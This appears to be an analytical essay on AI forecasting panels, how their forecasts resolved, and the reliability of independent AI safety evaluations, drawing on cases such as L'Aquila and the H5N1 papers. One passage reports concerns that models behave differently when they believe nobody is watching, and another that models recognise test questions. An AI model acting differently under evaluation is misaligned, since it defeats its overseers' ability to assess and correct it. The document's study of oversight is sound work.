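The institute has run a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025, and plans to continue until 2028. The members and methods appear in a working paper by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In the first three rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey:

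| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| AI policy experts | 119 |
| Computer scientists | 76 |
| AI industry employees | 76 |
| Economists | 68 |

About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The institute runs a survey of five or six questions roughly once a month, and had run nine by June 2026. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of answers, and there are prizes for accuracy.

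People with strong views may be more willing to join such a panel. Many people in the effective altruism movement worry about AI risk, and 28% of the experts who responded had ties to it, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave the experts with these ties less weight to correct for this, the overall results barely changed.

#### What has resolved so far

Most of the panel's questions concern 2027 or later. But AI has already passed some of the forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared several with the results in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and the institute's own reports supply these figures:

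| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Average well below 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
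| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The third row measures each task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that the panel made that forecast in April and May, when the record was 1.5 hours. A new model doubled the record before the survey closed.

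Scoring forecasts early can mislead. A record can only rise, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in May, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. A list of forecasts that have already failed will therefore contain mostly underestimates, even if the forecasters had no bias. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because the forecast in the last row had reached its date, and only 23% of experts had expected a FrontierMath score of 90% or more by 2030.

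Forecasters have done better over shorter periods, since a year of unexpectedly fast progress moves a score much less than five years of it. In a separate survey of predictions for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the largest error on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%.

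Some forecasters treat the underestimates since 2022 as one large mistake, because they all stem from the same advances, and expect future errors to be more evenly split between too high and too low. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly, fails for AI because the pace of progress is increasing. The record so far doesn't show which explanation is right. Todd, who also underestimated progress, says that in early 2025 he had placed his forecasts between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and the faster one continued.

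#### When the panel is also the judge

Some of the things people most want to know have no agreed measure, so the institute sometimes asks the panel to predict its own future opinion. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, roughly a system that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

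Asking experts to predict how their own panel will later judge AI progress gives a clear answer to a vague question, but it makes the predictors the judges, and the panel's membership may change. The wording is also easy to misread. In 2025 the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers objected. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still have answered 23%, if she expected that share of her colleagues to call it rapid.

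### Whose rule, and whose verdict

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and human judges decide whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

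Anthropic benefits from a high score, so its report is not fully independent. But outsiders had chosen the projects and the standard a year earlier, so Anthropic could not adjust either to suit its model. Fable 5.2 is also on general sale, so the researchers behind the index can test it themselves. An error in Anthropic's testing might explain a few percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold rise.

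OpenAI's goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 was defined much more loosely. When the company set the goal in 2025, it gave a deadline but did not specify which tasks the system would have to do or how often it would have to succeed. In September 2026 it announced that it had met the goal. Because it had not published a criterion in advance, outsiders could not check the announcement or say what would have counted as failure.

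OpenAI has since published figures that could have served as a criterion. It estimated that its agents, working without help in October, completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI would have met a goal of a third of such tasks and narrowly missed a goal of half. The result would depend just as much on the type of work, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

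The success rate also depends on which tasks the staff give the agents. As researchers learn what the agents do well, they will probably give them more of those tasks, and the rate could rise even if the agents stayed the same. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is more than a year away, so the company still has time to publish the tasks and the pass mark and to name an outside judge. Capability thresholds have the same weakness, because developers mostly apply them to their own models.

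### Forecasts of catastrophe

LEAP has also asked about catastrophes caused by AI that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's forecasts depended on how fast AI advances by 2030:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Brier score is almost useless for forecasts of an AI catastrophe this century. If the century ends without one, someone who said 2% will score 0.0004 and someone who said 10% will score 0.01. Both are close to a perfect score of 0. The outcome would be only weak evidence for the lower forecast, which gave it a probability of 98% rather than 90%, a ratio of about 1.09 to 1. If the catastrophe does happen, the score will come too late to help anyone prepare. Forecasters also cannot accumulate the hundreds of separate outcomes needed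 to show whose probabilities are better.

Early indicators are one substitute. The panel also forecasts smaller disasters, such as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and superforecasters gave it 70%. People could score such forecasts within their working lives, but a good score would be evidence about catastrophe only if the smaller events lead to the larger one, which is itself a forecast that nobody has scored. Some panel members expect a small disaster to prompt protective laws, which might make a large one less likely. An indicator can also change without an equal change in the danger it stands for. For example, AI passed the virology test years early without a matching gain in the laboratory.

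Conditional forecasts have a different use, which is to record in advance what would change an expert's mind. An expert might put the annual risk of a particular kind of epidemic at 0.3% and say that it would be 1.5% after a certain test result. If that result arrives, she has to raise her estimate or explain what was wrong with the test. It is still hard to find out whether 1.5% was right, because the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86% at that risk and 97% at 0.3%.

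Half of a conditional forecast also goes unscored, because AI progress will be either slow or rapid. Even near-term forecasts may have to wait to be scored, because the panel's scenarios don't end until 2030. The panel's median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The actual total will be available years before anyone knows which forecast to compare it with.

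Such forecasts also do not isolate the effect of AI progress. For example, rapid progress might come with fierce competition between countries, and that competition could account for part of the extra risk. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about elections. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory does not show that its policies were the cause.

The remaining substitute is to trust people who have been right about shorter-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, however, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so the records so far give no reason to prefer the worried forecasters or the calm ones. A forecaster who is often wrong about next year still deserves less trust about the end of the century. Only 38 questions had resolved, and many of those had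 nothing to do with AI. The next large group resolves in 2030.

AI systems could make long-range forecasts much cheaper to produce, but they do not solve the scoring problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, they had probably matched superforecasters on a continuous forecasting test by July 2026. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection matters here because questions about catastrophe are long-term. When the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. They have also underestimated AI progress, as people have.

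## When public review is reliable and when it misleads

Checking a reviewer's judgments against what turns out to be true shows how accurate they are. But an accurate judgment can still mislead people if officials misreport it, and it achieves little if nobody has to respond to it.

### False reassurance: L'Aquila

In January 2009 small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, made a series of earthquake predictions based on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground. According to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), at least two were false alarms, but the predictions caused widespread public concern. After a magnitude 4.1 shock on 30 March, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department ordered a meeting of the Major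 Risks Commission, the standing body that advises the government on such hazards (Physics World).

The commission met in L'Aquila the next day and concluded that there was no reason to consider a series of small earthquakes "a sure precursor of a strong event". This was correct but gave residents very little information, because scientists know of no sure precursor. Residents needed to know how much the small earthquakes had raised the danger.

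Officials were far more reassuring. Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* reports that Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, recorded a television interview shortly before the meeting. He said that the small earthquakes posed no danger and that scientists had told him the situation was "favourable", because the fault was discharging energy. When a journalist prompted him, he encouraged people to have a glass of wine. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* reports that after the meeting he and the mayor told the press that the scientists did not expect a major earthquake.

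At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people and drove over 65,000 from their homes. It released roughly 500 to 2,000 times as much energy as the shock of 30 March, depending on the magnitude scale used. Small earthquakes therefore could not have released enough energy to make the fault safe.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis, the official who had told the public there was no danger, and the six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had argued that the reassurance led some of the victims to stay indoors that night. An appeal court cleared the six experts in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court made the six acquittals final on 20 November 2015, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Science Chronicle (2016)).

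#### What the international commission advised

The Civil Protection Department had appointed the international commission within weeks of the earthquake. Its members stressed that the chance of a large earthquake can change enormously from week to week while staying below 1% a day. For example, a swarm might raise the daily chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An official who then called a large earthquake unlikely and a critic who said the danger was 100 times greater than usual would both be right.

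The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting recommended publishing both kinds of information continuously, even when the danger is low, so that people do not rely on rumours. It also wanted an independent panel to interpret forecasts and evaluate predictions such as Giuliani's. Separate rules, written in advance and supported by cost-benefit analysis, would set the probability at which officials take each protective step. Scientists would then not need to understate a probability to keep people calm.

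The commission acknowledged that nobody had convincingly shown that short-term forecasts improve public safety. Its panel would also report to the head of the Civil Protection Department, who might want to calm the public again. Regular publication is therefore the more important safeguard, because an official would find it harder to call a situation "favourable" if a public website already showed that the danger had risen a hundredfold.

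An AI company could make the same mistake by announcing that a model is safe when its evaluators reported only that they found no problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every evaluation produce a public statement of what the evaluators examined, the result and its limits. The result would apply only to the version and use of the system that they evaluated. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not get a clean result by withholding information.

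### Publication that may spread the danger: the H5N1 papers

Detailed evidence of a danger can sometimes help someone cause it. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, although doctors may have missed many mild cases.

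The board first advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. It reversed its position three months later, after the scientists had revised both papers:

| Announced | Paper | Advice | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2011 | Both | Withhold key details | Unanimous |
| 30 March 2012 | Kawaoka, revised | Publish in full | Unanimous |
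| 30 March 2012 | Fouchier, revised | Publish the data, methods and conclusions, with some clarifications | 12 to 6 |

Those who wanted to withhold the details argued that misuse or an accident could cause a pandemic, and that nobody can take back a published method. If caution proved unnecessary, the journals could still publish later. Supporters of publication replied that health agencies needed the results to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that other scientists had to be able to check the work. Many people had already seen the details, and no system existed for sharing them only with people who had a legitimate need.

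By March the scientists' further explanations had made the viruses seem less dangerous to the board than they had at first, which was a good reason to reconsider. The lack of a system for restricted sharing was a weaker reason, because it showed only that governments had not prepared one. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had designed the March meeting to produce a vote for publication. A biased agenda is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because the vote on Kawaoka's paper was unanimous, but it might have affected the closer vote on Fouchier's.

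Both papers were in print by the end of June 2012. The board became involved only after the scientists had finished the experiments, when little remained to decide except what to publish. A US policy issued in March 2012 was meant to fix this by requiring government agencies to look for such risks in the research they fund. Deciding early also gives reviewers time to arrange secure access for people who need the details.

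AI evaluators have a similar problem with tests of dangerous skills. AISI recognises that openness about methods could help others reproduce a worrying capability, and treats what to share as an open question. But secrecy can hide poor work. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI finds that companies often reveal very little about their biological tests, and doubts that the need to protect dangerous information fully explains this. A company could keep the questions secret and still publish the verdict of an outside expert who had seen them.

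### Dependence on the companies under review

That outside expert would usually need the company's permission, and the company may allow little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before its release in five working days, but got four. AEF-1, a standard several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and disclosed the reason.

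If a company can release a model unless evaluators find a serious problem, a short test favours the company. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, argues partly for this reason that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. The essay goes too far in concluding that evaluations are harmful, since SecureBio's disclosure gave readers a reason to distrust a clean result. But its criticism is right about any process that treats an unfinished test as a pass.

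#### Money and personal ties

Evaluators can depend on a company even if it does not pay them. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their staff. But it has disclosed that the access to unreleased models and free computing power it gets from these companies gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

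Anthropic's new arrangement creates a more obvious conflict of interest. In September 2026 it chose Accenture, a consulting firm, to provide "embedded" evaluators, who will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

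AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears to fail this condition because it also has an arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Its findings could still be correct, but outsiders will have good reason to look for other evidence before accepting a favourable one.

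Excluding anyone with past connections to AI companies would leave few people able to evaluate the companies' most advanced models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI (2026)* instead emphasises disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. But disclosure does little about shared beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and company staff often have the same friends and similar views about which AI risks matter. This could lead evaluators to exaggerate some dangers and overlook others.

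#### Who controls publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, relying partly on unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators publish as late as 5 October 2026. Both had publicly supported editorial independence the month before. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions.

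A company that can block reports can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose that 30 out of 100 evaluations find a serious problem, and the company blocks 15 of those 30 reports. Readers would then see 85 reports, and only 15 of them (18%) would describe a serious problem. Evaluators could prevent this by registering each evaluation publicly before it starts, so that outsiders would notice a missing report.

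#### Pooled funding and legal rights

Banks once chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could try another agency if they did not get the grade they wanted. Many securities with top ratings lost much of their value in the 2008 financial crisis. To avoid similar pressure on AI evaluators, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Contributing 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI would cost each leading company about $10 million to $50 million.

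Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, so money is evidently not the main obstacle for the richest companies. The fund's advantage is that a company could not choose a lenient evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would make payments compulsory and let a company object to an evaluator only because of a documented conflict or lack of expertise. They would also forbid evaluators from selling the company advice on fixing the problems they find. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate after a set period, though each replacement would need time to learn the company's systems.

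Outside review does not help if a company can refuse access. NPR reported that no law required outside evaluations. This was true of laws in force, but NPR overlooked one that Illinois had already passed. That law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The auditors will still have a conflict of interest because the developers commission them.

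The law also needs to be specific about access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, so a company could claim that four days was appropriate. A minimum of 20 working days would at least be easy to check.

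Government evaluators are not paid by companies, but they can be just as hard to check. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that the secret US framework prevents outsiders from learning who the evaluators are. A government can also depend on other governments. In a joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya contributed new fraud and phishing tests, but they were run on another participant's platform and Kenya did not set the scoring (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently? (2026)*).

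### Findings that nobody has to answer

Independent evaluators may still have little effect on what companies do. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is an attempt to measure this. Stephen Casper and his co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings in three steps:

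| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about advanced models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings without a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented | 154 (86%) |

A company's response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

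The 86% figure may include serious findings that companies fixed without announcing the fix or without crediting the evaluator. If companies publicly credit evaluators for only half of their fixes, the true response rate would be 28% rather than 14%. The study also starts from published reports, so it could miss problems that evaluators reported privately and companies fixed before release. The study is strong evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company responded, but much weaker evidence about how often companies did.

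The Belfer Center study recommends formal rules for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs. American transport safety offers a partial example. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department. The board publishes the status of each recommendation and whether it considers the response acceptable. AI evaluators could keep a similar list even before a law required companies to reply.

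Some findings require action as well as a reply. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that outside evaluators can examine a system and warn about it but cannot stop its release. They want companies to publish how many decisions were challenged and how many changed as a result. Later, a contract or law could give an outsider the power to stop a system. They compare this with stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level fixed in advance so that nobody has to decide during a panic.

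### Tests that lose their value

Publishing a test and its pass mark lets others check the result, but companies also learn what to prepare for. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had cheated by installing software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Investigators had discovered the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

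Adaptation is harder to measure for AI, because a higher score may just mean a better model. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning the best models scored near the maximum and too close together to rank. This shows that tests quickly stop being useful for comparing the best models, but it doesn't show that anyone cheated.

Comparing an old test with a new one of equal difficulty gives better evidence. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had learned features of the old set. The most advanced models showed little sign of this.

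Companies can also benefit from choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public ranking before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest-scoring one would appear about two standard errors better than it really was. Real versions differ in quality, so this figure illustrates the bias but doesn't estimate Meta's advantage.

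Models might also adapt to being evaluated. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that developers were losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more optimistic about current models, and told NPR there was strong evidence that they do not game tasks to pursue goals beyond the task itself. The two views are compatible, because a model could behave differently during a test without a long-term plan.

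#### Held-out tests and sunset clauses

A held-out test, whose questions the developer has not seen, prevents a company from training on the answers. But if the company operates the computers that run the test, it can see the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation (2025)* therefore argues for arrangements that protect both the evaluator's questions and the company's model. Even with these arrangements, a model can still recognise that an unfamiliar question is probably a test, so Apollo Research wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

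Evaluators also need to replace tests that no longer distinguish between models. Under a sunset clause, a test could stop counting after a certain date or once several models come close to the maximum score. Without one, a company can keep quoting a good result on a test that has become too easy. But a new test makes it harder to compare models over time, so evaluators should run the old and new tests together for a while.

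Replacing test questions is expensive because often only a few experts can write the most useful ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling (2026)* argues that private companies spend too little on writing tests because everyone benefits from a valid test but its producer bears the cost. This argument is plausible, and it supports using a pooled fund to pay for new tests as well as evaluators' fees.

### Repeated alarms

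Review bodies often worry that people will stop listening after too many false alarms. Tornado warnings offer some of the best evidence, since about three quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in areas with a higher rate of recent false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The researchers tried to account for other differences between the areas, but these could still explain part of the result.

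A later study by JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues suggests otherwise. Their survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents would take shelter. People generally believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. However, the survey relied on what people said they did, which may differ from what they do when a siren sounds.

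The evidence therefore does not justify keeping quiet about a serious danger merely to protect the public's attention. Explaining why a warning ended, as astronomers did for asteroid 2024 YR4, is justified because people who understand that new measurements removed a real uncertainty have less reason to distrust the next warning.

Nobody appears to have measured whether people pay less attention to AI warnings as they hear more of them. But warnings can become less useful even if people keep listening. If companies put every new model in the same high-risk category because they cannot rule out danger, the category no longer helps anyone decide which model to examine first. A company could avoid this by publishing how strong the evidence of danger is, along with the precautions it has taken.

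### Conditions for reliable review

AI review comes closest to being reliable when a released model demonstrates an ability that others can test for themselves. It is least reliable when a company claims that an unreleased model lacks a dangerous ability. The table compares current AI review with older bodies that meet each condition at least for some claims:

| Condition | Where an older body meets it | Does AI review meet it in December 2026? |
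|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed beforehand | The asteroid network notifies governments above a 1% chance of impact | **Partly.** Companies publish thresholds, but many are vague and companies can change them. The US government keeps its framework secret. |
| Independent replication | Other laboratories try to reproduce a new element | **Partly.** Outsiders can repeat many tests on released models, but few can test unreleased ones. |
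| Access | Agreements oblige states to admit nuclear inspectors, though some refuse | **Mostly no.** Evaluators usually need the company's consent and may get only a few days. |
| Observable outcomes | An earthquake either happens in the stated window or does not | **Partly.** A successful demonstration is observable. The absence of an ability is not, and forecasts of catastrophe are almost impossible to score. |
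| A downgrade rule | The asteroid network must issue a new notice when the chance falls below 1% | **No.** No major AI reviewer has a public rule for what evidence would lower a model's risk status. |
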